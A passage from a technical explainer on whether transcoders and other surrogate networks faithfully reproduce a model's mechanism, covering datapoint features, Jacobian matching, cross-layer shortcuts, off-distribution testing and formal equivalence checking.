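A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the original model. Checking this directly would require already knowing the original's mechanism, so researchers usually test a consequence of faithfulness. For example, Ameisen and colleagues change an intermediate quantity in both models and measure how similar the downstream effects are.

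Training a transcoder minimizes the squared error between its output and the output of the MLP it replaces, plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features. Neither term depends on how the MLP computes its output. If two transcoders have no error, but one uses three features on an input and the other uses only one, the second scores better.

Ameisen and colleagues built a surrogate for a single prompt by measuring the transcoder's error at each layer and adding it back as a fixed correction. The surrogate matches the original model exactly at every layer on that prompt, but this is no evidence about mechanism, because the correction would produce the same match for any transcoder. When the team changed intermediate quantities in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

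### A feature for a single data point

Olah produced an unfaithful transcoder on purpose, in a case simple enough to see what went wrong. (The August 2025 note that describes it is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.) The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which requires two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

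In the training data, each number was either 0 or drawn at random between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data found the two-neuron solution almost exactly.

Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, for example in 5% of the training data. The original model has no special treatment for p. The transcoder acquired one, a feature that switches on for p and adds p to the output:

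p · ReLU(c·(x1 + x2 + x3) − b)

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. For example, if c is 1 and b is 2, the ReLU gives 1 on p, so this one feature produces the outputs (1, 1, 1) that would otherwise take three features. The features that normally handle x1, x2 and x3 had shifted so that they stayed off on p.

Datapoint features of this kind form only when the transcoder's training data repeats an input and its objective penalizes active features. Handling the repeated input p with one feature instead of three lowers the penalty, and p must recur often enough for that reduction to matter. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorization depended on their product.

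Internet text contains many repeated passages, so both conditions probably hold for language models. But language models themselves memorize some of those passages, and in those cases a datapoint feature would be a correct description. One can't tell which case applies from the transcoder alone.

### Matching Jacobians

On p, the original and the transcoder give the same output for different reasons, which shows in their derivatives. If we lower x1 from 1 to 0.9, the original's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's ReLU falls to 0.9, so its outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian is the table of each output's derivative with respect to each input. For the first three inputs and outputs, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's has ones in all nine entries.

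Olah therefore proposed adding a third term to the objective, the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians' entries. Here six entries differ by 1, so the term equals 6.

For a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian contains much of the information one would want from the weights. It is the sum, over the neurons that are on, of each neuron's outgoing weights times its incoming weights. In the two-neuron example network, both neurons are on at (3, 0), and the Jacobian there is 2·(1, −2) − (3, 1) = (−1, −5). Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the Jacobian. Across many inputs, it also reflects which neurons are on together.

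Computing the full table for a language model's MLP at every training step would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead picks a random direction v and compares only how the two outputs change along v, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the example, suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1. For v = (1, 1, 1), the difference between the two changes is (2, 2, 2), with a squared length of 12. For v = (1, 1, −1), it is (0, 0, 2), with a squared length of 4. Two of the eight directions give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6, as before.

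With this term in the objective, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for x1, x2 and x3 were still slightly off.

A transcoder can also satisfy the new term without becoming faithful. The feature ReLU(100·x1 − 99.99) outputs only 0.01 at x1 = 1, but its slope there is 100. Features like this, with large weights and a strongly negative bias, can correct the derivatives at the training inputs while adding almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on activation size. Olah saw this in training and found that a penalty closer to a plain count of active features made it much less of a problem.

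A perfect match may not be desirable. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts. If one active concept is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten responses would be more accurate but harder to interpret.

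### A two-step computation that becomes one step

Olah also gives a reason to think that a transcoder's mechanism cannot differ too much from the original model's. An ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time and must produce that layer's actual output from its actual input. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same list in memory after every step are probably the same program. The absolute-value transcoder used a different mechanism despite this constraint, but the difference was confined to a single layer.

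Cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues used, relax the limit because their features can also contribute to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed what this allows with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a can differ from b and c from d. One neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs and switches on only if both pairs differ.

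The team trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer learned to use the first layer's results, as the original does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features at all. Instead, eight features in its first layer worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input patterns for which the answer is true, and the other four handled pairs that don't differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly.

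The cross-layer transcoder matched the original network perfectly after every layer but used a different mechanism. It produced the right first-layer results but computed the final answer directly from a, b, c and d instead of using them. In the original, the final answer depends on those results, so cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network.

Lange and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature's penalty depends on its activation times the length of a single vector containing its outgoing weights to all layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined vector has length √9 = 3. If nine separate features each wrote to one layer instead, their lengths would add up to 9. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so further writing adds even less to it. Lange and colleagues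 suggest computing the length for each layer separately and adding up the results, but had not tried it. In an informal trial on another language model, the change made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread over the layers.

One reply to the study was that a single layer can compute this function perfectly well, so it may not matter that the transcoder does so. Lange and colleagues answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original solved the task, and the original took two steps. (Whether this difference matters when it has no effect on outputs is itself in dispute.)

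A more serious objection is that lookup tables become impractical for larger problems. Suppose there are n pairs of inputs, and the answer is true if the members of every pair differ. The two-step method needs 2n + 1 neurons, while a table needs a feature for each of the 2^n true patterns. For two pairs, the table is smaller, with four features against five neurons. For 20 pairs, it needs about a million features against 41 neurons. A transcoder could never store a table like that for everything a language model computes, but it only needs entries for the patterns that occur in its training data, and entries for the most common patterns save the most.

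### A lookup table that is right throughout a region

Sixteen inputs are very few, and one might expect the lookup table to fail on anything in between. The following simplified version, constructed here and not taken from the study, shows that it need not. The two-step network is

ReLU(ReLU(a − b − 1) + ReLU(b − a − 1) + ReLU(c − d − 1) + ReLU(d − c − 1) − 1)

and the lookup table has one neuron for each true pattern:

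ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

If the input equals a neuron's pattern, that neuron's sum is 4 − 3 = 1. Any other input gives that neuron a sum of −1 or less. The table therefore returns 1 for the four true patterns and 0 for the other twelve inputs, as the two-step network does.

The two networks also agree everywhere in the box where all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. Let u be the distance between a and b, and v the distance between c and d, so that both are at most 2 in the box. The first layer of the two-step network then contributes ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(v − 1), where each term is at most 1. Their total can exceed 1 only if both are positive, and then the output is u + v − 3. In the lookup table, the largest of the four sums is u + v − 3, and the others are at most 2 − 3 = −1. Both networks therefore compute ReLU(u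 + v − 3) throughout the box.

| Input (a, b, c, d) | Two-step network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

At the last input, outside the box, a and b are 3 apart. The first layer of the two-step network gives 2, which is enough to switch on the final neuron even though c and d are equal. In the lookup table, no neuron's sum rises above 0. So only the two-step network allows a large difference in one pair to make up for no difference in the other.

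Comparing the Jacobians of the whole networks inside the box would not help, because functions that agree throughout a region also have the same derivatives inside it. The difference is visible only in intermediate quantities. For the input (1, −1, 1, 1), one first-layer neuron of the two-step network outputs 1 because a differs from b, while all four neurons of the lookup table output 0.

This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, even though the box is a proper four-dimensional region, because the networks have different layouts. The two-step network also violates one of the conditions that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues set. Its first-layer neurons switch inside the box only where the final neuron is not on, so their switching never affects the output there.

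### Signs of unfaithfulness in language models

In a real language model, nobody knows the true mechanism, so the evidence is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained transcoders on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. For Google's small Gemma 2 model, graphs based on a cross-layer transcoder showed nearly all of the contribution to the model's answer coming from the first two layers. Graphs based on ordinary transcoders showed it spread evenly over all layers.

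The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same answer. Gemma 2 correctly continues a passage of the MIT software license with the word "sell". With the ordinary transcoders, part of the explanation is a set of general features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. Steering the model against these features made it write "selling" instead, both in this passage and in a license text that the researchers had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the passage.

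The experiment with the made-up license favors the ordinary transcoders, since the model can't have memorized that text. But Lange and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the cross-layer transcoder being right without knowing the true mechanism. Also, different teams trained the two sets of transcoders for Gemma 2, so some of the contrast may come from training details.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder case. Given a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder left this out. The average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The researchers consider short graphs an advantage because they are easier to read, but some of the missing steps may occur in the original model.

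Another approach is to build a language model whose mechanism is known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP's output is by design a sum of a few fixed vectors, one for each active neuron, so a faithful transcoder should recover exactly those vectors. The cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match in the transcoder averaged 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output without seeing its input, averaged 0.465. Learning to map input to output evidently helps, but the transcoder's vectors were still far from the true ones.

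Comparing Jacobians is a test that works on ordinary language models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replaced and found that the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders got larger. One cause of poor matches is that each active feature contributes only one direction to a transcoder's output. With 50 active features, small changes to the input can move the output in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP may respond in thousands. The paper's alternative replaces features with small linear maps, each active on only some inputs and able to act in many directions. At the same sparsity, its Jacobians matched the MLP's substantially better than the transcoders' did.

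Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same measurement for transcoders of Gemma 3, a later Google model, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians. A transcoder this sparse could come close to 1 only if the MLP responded mainly in a few directions. About 47 features are active at a time, and the layer's output has 2,560 entries. If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, even the best possible transcoder would score only √(47/2560), or about 0.14.

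The breakdown of the score by feature is more informative. The features that track a single neuron of the original MLP scored about 0.3 alone, as much as the whole transcoder, while the rest scored about 0.05. The rest make up roughly a third of the active features, so their smaller number can't explain the gap.

Features that don't track a neuron also tend to change from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest transcoders, which had a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were features that track a neuron. If a feature stood for a real part of the original's mechanism, we would expect it to appear in both runs.

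In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the concern about skipped steps, but a feature that correctly summarizes computation spread over several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

Researchers can also test a transcoder's explanation by intervening on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test is partly independent of the transcoder, because a transcoder that is wrong about the mechanism will tend to predict effects that don't occur. Ameisen and colleagues used their graphs to predict how strongly one feature influences another, then suppressed the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, so the graphs were a useful guide to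 what happens in the original, though they also got a good deal wrong.

### Training for faithfulness

Some recent methods train the surrogate to match more of the original's mechanism. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders in all layers together to match the original model's final output and its intermediate states. It also adds a "bridging loss", which runs one model's intermediate state through the other model's remaining layers. The answer should stay the same whichever model comes first. A test like this would expose the lookup table that replaced the XOR network, because the transcoder's second layer has no active features and could not produce the answer from the original's first-layer results alone.

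In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the original model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights, rather than fitting new features. They train a second network to estimate which pieces the model needs for each input. The split counts as faithful only if removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

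The words "in any combination" are there to rule out lookup tables. Suppose the original model multiplies its input by a single weight of 3, and the data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. We could split the weight into three pieces: 3 for use on the input 1, another 3 for use on the input 2, and −3 to make the total right. This split has a separate mechanism for each input, while the original model has one mechanism for both. Each input gives the correct output when only its own piece is left in place, so the split passes a test that removes all the unneeded pieces together. But removing only the −3 makes the weight 6, so the input 1 gives 6 instead of 3.

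A language model has too many combinations to try them all, so during training the method searches for the combinations that do the most damage and adjusts the pieces to withstand them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and got about 10,000 usable pieces. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

The result withstands a short search for damaging combinations but not a long one. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from their original values of 0 change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some ways of removing supposedly unneeded pieces therefore completely change the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method could withstand much more, but they don't aim for complete robustness. Many pieces have tiny effects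 that normally don't matter, and a long enough search can find a combination in which those effects add up. They haven't settled how much robustness a faithful description needs, and suggest judging it by the changes people would realistically want to make to the model.

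## Finding a mismatch with off-distribution inputs

Many tests of faithfulness compare derivatives or intermediate quantities. A simpler test is to run the surrogate and the original model on inputs unlike those used for fitting and check whether their outputs still match. Researchers have found mismatches this way that ordinary test data did not reveal, but whether they find one depends heavily on which inputs they try.

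### Simplified transformers on new bracket patterns

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}). The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models had two layers with one attention head each. The first head computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the most recent open bracket.

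The team then simplified the second head. An attention head scores a pair of vectors by turning one into a "query" and the other into a "key" and taking their inner product. They collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training strings, found the few directions that captured most of them, and discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original in nearly 100% of cases where the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

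The original model also did worse on strings nested more deeply than those in training, getting about 75% right. A version that kept only eight directions of the keys and queries did worse still, failing at depths of 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. The leading directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are usually enough for strings like those in training. Finer distinctions account for little of the variation in the keys and queries, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation discards them.

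A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. An attention head normally mixes information from many positions, but in another version the team made the second head copy only from the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on everything except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In some of these cases, the original gave the right bracket the highest score, but other positions contributed enough to make the answer wrong. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

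Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers that predicted the next character of Java functions, simplifying one attention head at a time. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It didn't fall noticeably on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The largest gaps were for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy earlier text, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

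### Two toy transformers with similar losses

Models can also come apart on new inputs when neither is a simplified version of the other. An amateur researcher trained two toy transformers on strings of 24 letters, each consisting of a random block of six letters repeated four times. One model had a single layer, modified to make copying easier, and the other had two layers. Their test losses were 1.24 and 1.40. (A lower loss means that a model gives the correct letters higher probabilities.)

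Based on the weights, the one-layer model seemed to copy the letter six places before the one it had to predict, while the two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest copy. Both rules give the same answer on the training strings, because all four blocks in each string are identical. The researcher therefore gave the models 12-letter strings made of two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured their losses on two possible continuations.

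| Next 12 letters | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| The first block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |

A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% per letter, and a loss of 6.42 to less than 0.2%. The two-layer model therefore gave almost no probability to the continuation that the one-layer model preferred. The weights were less useful for predicting the behavior of the one-layer model, whose two losses were fairly close.

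Difficult inputs from the training distribution would not have shown a difference between the models. Both did much worse than usual on strings with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, but their losses were the same, at 2.31.

### Transcoders on unfamiliar text

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested transcoders for GPT-2 and a version of Pythia on three kinds of unfamiliar text: recent web pages, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. They replaced one layer's output with the transcoder's and measured the change in the model's loss. For GPT-2, the change was 0.028 on the web pages, 0.020 on the filings and 0.047 on the prompts. A change of 0.047 alters the typical probability of the correct next token by only about 5%. These figures all come from unfamiliar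 text, so they don't show how much worse the transcoders performed there than on familiar text.

The team's explanation is that a layer's outputs vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which differ from one kind of text to another. A transcoder learns the directions that matter in its training text, so it reproduces outputs along other directions badly. Lim and colleagues proved that the avoidable part of this error lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the training text's directions and the new text's. In a toy ReLU network, a sparse autoencoder's error rose steadily as they moved the inputs away from the training distribution.

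They then corrected the transcoders' output vectors using about 2,000 samples of the layer's activity on the new text, without changing which features switched on. For GPT-2 on the prompts, this cut the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.001, so most of the error came from output vectors that suited other text. For Pythia, the change in loss fell only from 0.035 to 0.028. A corrected transcoder is also a surrogate fitted to the distribution it is tested on, so its better match is no stronger evidence about mechanism than the original fit was.

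Researchers can also test whether features still track a concept when the text changes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder's features with ordinary logistic regression on eight altered datasets. Some had text in another language, and one had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The feature-based classifiers often did worse. This may mean the features track a concept less reliably in unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder disagrees with the model.

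### Five ways to choose the inputs

| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss | Networks it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | outputs | small regions; anything that requires a realistic shape or sentence | any that one can run |
| Structured changes | outputs | differences that nobody thought to test | any that one can run |
| Searching lines for changes of slope | precise raw outputs | regions that no line crosses | about 100,000 weights from outputs alone; far more with the weights |
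| Gradient search for disagreement | gradients, or very many outputs | regions that the search never reaches | any that one can train |
| Formal equivalence checking | both sets of weights | nothing in the chosen region if the check finishes, apart from rounding errors | about 3 million weights, in small regions |

Noise is the easiest off-distribution input to generate. The copies of the clothing classifier gave very different outputs on it, although two models can also agree on noise by chance.

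Structured changes, such as the bracket patterns, are more like an ordinary experiment. The tester has to guess which change will matter. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because pet owners use phones and wildlife photographers use better equipment. Professional portraits of pets would expose this, but only someone who already suspected that the network relied on these traces would think to try them.

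We can compare two ReLU networks exactly along a whole line segment. Between kinks, both outputs are linear, and so is their difference, which must therefore be largest at a kink or an end of the segment. Take the two-neuron network and the version whose second term is −ReLU(x1 + x2 − 5), on the segment from x1 = −5 to 5 with x2 = 0. The original has kinks at −3 and 2, and the other network has kinks at −3 and 5. The outputs are equal at −5, −3 and 2. At 5 they are 7 and 16, so the largest difference on the segment is 9.

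Finding the kinks takes few queries, on the order of h·log(h) for one hidden layer of h neurons, according to Jagielski and colleagues. But a line covers very little of a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a few thousand lines may all miss the region where two networks differ. The method also works only for networks with kinks, which excludes those with smooth activation functions.

### Searching for disagreement

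Golan and colleagues wanted to find out which of several image classifiers was most like human vision. The classifiers agreed on nearly all natural images, as expected of accurate models, since two classifiers that are both right about an image give it the same label. The team therefore used the models to generate "controversial stimuli", images that two models confidently put in different classes.

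Suppose model A should see a 7 in an image and model B a 3. The team's score for the image is the smallest of four numbers:

min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7, and so on. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7, the score is 0.8. If both models give 0.9 to 7, the last number is 0.1, so the score can't exceed that. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if its score reached 0.75.

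They did this for nine classifiers of handwritten digits, with 90 combinations of digits for each of the 36 pairs of models. Most of the classifiers had learned only to map images to labels. When two of these were paired, the search usually produced images in which each model detected a different digit and people saw none. When at least one of the pair had learned what each digit looks like, the search almost always produced a recognizable digit.

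This search takes much less computation when the weights are known. In the digit experiment, the team estimated gradients from outputs alone. For an image of 784 pixels, the simplest way to do this takes 785 runs of each model per step. One of their searches took 373 steps, which would require about 290,000 runs of each model. With the weights, each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through each model.

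A failed search is weak evidence that two models agree everywhere, because the search may have stopped too early. For example, the two-neuron network and its linear surrogate have zero difference inside the unit square, so the gradient of the difference is also zero there, and a search that starts inside the square never moves. A search that starts from (2, 0.5), where the second neuron is on, moves in the direction (3, 1), and the difference grows without limit. It therefore helps to start from many points and to set a boundary, since the search may otherwise move to enormous inputs.

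One can also restrict the search to realistic inputs. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six image networks with the same architecture but different training as models of how people judge the similarity of faces. Its search adjusted the settings of a face generator instead of individual pixels, so every image was still a face. On these faces, one network matched people's judgments significantly better than the other five, and a second set of faces from a new starting point gave the same result.

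A search can't change a word in a language model's input by a small amount. But a transcoder's input is a list of numbers, so we could search for the input on which the transcoder and the MLP differ most. However, there may be no text that produces that input.

### Checking a whole region

All these methods leave untested inputs between the tested ones. A formal equivalence checker instead bounds the difference between two networks' outputs over an entire region of inputs.

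Comparing the two networks' output ranges is straightforward but works badly. Suppose we change the −6 in the two-neuron network to −5.9 and compare the two versions on the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 2. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 5, and the second's between 0 and 2, or 2.1 in the changed version. So the original network's output must lie between −2 and 10, and the changed network's between −2.1 and 10. From these ranges alone, the two outputs could be 12 apart.

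Differential verification tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. The second neuron's sum differs by 0.1 between the networks at every input. A ReLU can't increase a difference, so the neuron's output differs by at most 0.1. The networks are otherwise identical, so their outputs also differ by at most 0.1. In a similar example, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the idea to two copies of the same network and gets a difference of exactly zero, which analyzing each copy separately fails to show.

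Teuber and colleagues built this idea into a tool called VeryDiff, which splits a region in half and tries again whenever its bounds are too loose. They tested it on pruned networks, the largest of which had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. On digit classifiers, with two minutes per case, VeryDiff proved that outputs matched within the tolerance in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best general-purpose checker. However, the general-purpose checker found 110 mismatches and VeryDiff found 62, so the general-purpose checker may be the better choice for exposing a bad surrogate.

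These proofs cover only small changes to particular images. Over a large region, two networks usually disagree somewhere near the boundary between two classes, so agreement across the whole region can't be proved. Teuber and colleagues suggest checking only inputs on which the original model is confident. If it gives a class a probability of at least 90%, that class's raw score is at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above every other. The surrogate must then give the same label unless it changes one of these gaps by more than 2.2. For small networks that classify particle collisions, this allowed proofs over much larger regions, but some held only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident.

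Differential verification also depends on matching neurons between the two models. Its advantage shrinks as their weights become less similar, and a decision tree has no neurons to match. If pruning has removed neurons, dummy neurons that always output zero can replace them, as in *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026). Li, Song and Li also require outputs to match on only a given share of a region, because a strict check would reject a useful compressed network over a single rare input. That makes sense for compression, but when testing mechanism, we may want to find that rare input.

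*MUC-G4* (2025) reused parts of proofs about an original network to check compressed versions of it. This worked better for quantized networks, whose weights are rounded, than for pruned ones, probably because rounding leaves most neurons' on and off states unchanged, while pruning changes more of them.

Language models are far too large for such proofs over continuous regions. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers large models, but it compares versions of the same model written in different software frameworks, rather than a model and a surrogate with its own weights.

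Another option is to limit the claim to a finite list of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves that a small part of a model the size of GPT-2 chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the prompts would be enough to check this, but the proof also covers small changes to the model's final hidden state. To make the proof possible, Somani had to remove some of the model's operations and replace an attention head with a short program, so the result doesn't apply to the original model. The parts extracted in earlier attempts were almost always right on new prompts, but none was right on all of them. For a similar task with brackets, only a version that kept all 144 attention heads was exact.

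### Why the worst cases are so hard

No method can be fast for every pair of networks. For testers who see only outputs, the hard case is the network from Jagielski and colleagues that outputs zero unless k chosen pixels all fall in narrow ranges. For each chosen pixel, three neurons form a hat function with a height of 1. The network adds up the k hat functions, subtracts k − 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if all k pixels lie well within their ranges.

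If each pixel has p possible values, finding the exception can take on the order of p^k queries. With k = 10 and p = 256, a network with only 30 neurons in its first layer can require about 10^24 queries (2^80). At a billion queries per second, that would take about 38 million years.

Knowing all the weights removes this obstacle, but Jagielski and colleagues also prove that even then, testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target.

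Take the numbers 4, 7, 11 and 19 and the target 23. Four inputs, each 0 or 1, indicate which numbers to include, so the total is

s = 4·x1 + 7·x2 + 11·x3 + 19·x4

One network always outputs 0. The other computes

ReLU(s − 22.5) − 2·ReLU(s − 23) + ReLU(s − 23.5)

This is 0.5 if s is 23 and 0 for every other whole number, so the networks differ only if some of the numbers add up to 23, as 4 and 19 do here. Trying every input is feasible with four numbers, which give 16 inputs, but not with 100, which give 2^100.

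### Why ordinary mismatches are easier to find

These results show that some pairs of networks are hard to compare, but typical pairs may be easier. The first construction needs groups of neurons whose weights cancel everywhere except in a tiny region. Ordinary training doesn't favor such groups, because a special output in that region isn't rewarded if the data never reach it. A neuron that starts with random weights is typically active across a large part of the input space, so differences left over from such neurons should be much easier to find. The worst case matters more if someone may have deliberately hidden a behavior in a model.

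The subset-sum construction is also easy in many cases. If the 100 numbers are whole numbers below 1,000, their subsets have fewer than 100,000 possible totals, and a computer can quickly find which ones occur. Other hard cases don't need large weights. Teuber and colleagues build logical formulas out of ReLUs, so that finding a mismatch means solving the formula, but larger formulas need more neurons.

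Finding one mismatch is also a smaller task than extracting a network or proving that two networks agree. An extraction attack has to rule out every exception, while a tester can stop at the first input where the outputs differ, and anyone can confirm the mismatch by running both models on that input. The two-neuron network and its linear surrogate disagree on about 23% of the square of side 2, so ten random points from it have about a 93% chance of including a mismatch.

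The experiments with brackets and letters support the same conclusion, since a few well-chosen changes were enough to find a mismatch. But we can't use them to determine how many mismatches remain hidden, because an experiment that misses a mismatch looks the same as one where none exists.

### What both sets of weights add

A tester who has both sets of weights can work out which inputs to try. In the network with the tiny exception, the biases of the 30 first-layer neurons give the edges of the ten hats, so the tester can read them instead of running up to 2^80 queries.

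The same is true of less extreme networks. On the line through x in the direction v, a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b switches at x + tv, where t = −(w·x + b)/(w·v). For the two-neuron network, on the line through the origin along x1, this gives t = −3 and t = 2 without any queries. An MLP with 10,000 ReLU neurons needs only 10,000 such divisions per line.

We can also look for an input that separates a particular neuron from its replacement. The two-neuron network has a neuron with sum 3·x1 + x2 − 6, which the modified version replaces with one with sum x1 + x2 − 5. To separate them, we need an input that makes the first sum positive and the second negative. Both conditions are linear, so a standard solver can find such a point even with thousands of inputs. One solution is (3, 0), where the networks output 9 and 12. In deeper layers, the conditions are linear only while each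 earlier neuron stays on or stays off, so the solver may have to try many combinations of these states.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with MLP neurons, counting a feature as a match if its incoming and outgoing weights both pointed in nearly the same directions as the neuron's. In one layer of Gemma 3, 78% of the neurons had at least one match in a transcoder with 32,000 features. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 features and then stopped rising. A targeted search for a mismatch could start with the unmatched neurons. It could also try inputs that strongly activate a neuron but not its matching feature, because matching features were typically active only about a third as often as their neurons. Other features may make up the difference, so each candidate input still has to be run through both models.

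Even with full access to the weights, a search can't find a mismatch where none exists, such as inside the box where the two-step XOR network and its lookup table agree.

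## What agreement and disagreement reveal about mechanism

Two networks can work differently even if they agree on every input. They can also work the same way on natural inputs while disagreeing on unnatural ones. Small examples show how both happen.

### Two ways to find the larger number

We can compute max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, with either of these formulas:

x + ReLU(y − x)

y + ReLU(x − y)

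The formulas x + ReLU(y − x) and y + ReLU(x − y) both give the larger of x and y. The first starts from x and adds the amount by which y exceeds it, if any. The second starts from y and adds the amount by which x exceeds it, if any. They agree for every pair of numbers because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. For x = 2 and y = 5, the first gives 2 + 3 and the second gives 5 + 0. If we force the ReLU's output to 0 at this input, the first gives 2 but the second still gives 5.

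Both formulas add an input directly to the output, which an ordinary ReLU network can't do. But x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so we can rewrite them as two networks with three neurons each:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y − x)

ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x − y)

No reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one of these networks for max(x, y) into the other. The identifiability theorems don't apply because the kinks of ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) cancel, so we can't tell from the output where these neurons switch on or off. We can move the switching point without changing the output, since ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(−x − c) − c equals x for any number c. All three neurons are needed, because no network with a single hidden layer of two neurons computes max(x, y).

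This cancellation needs exact weights, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that some such cases survive a slight change to the weights. Their theorem covers layouts with at least two hidden layers, two inputs, two outputs and two neurons in each hidden layer, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Each of these layouts has an open set of weights for which the network needs all its neurons but still has a continuous range of non-trivial equivalents.

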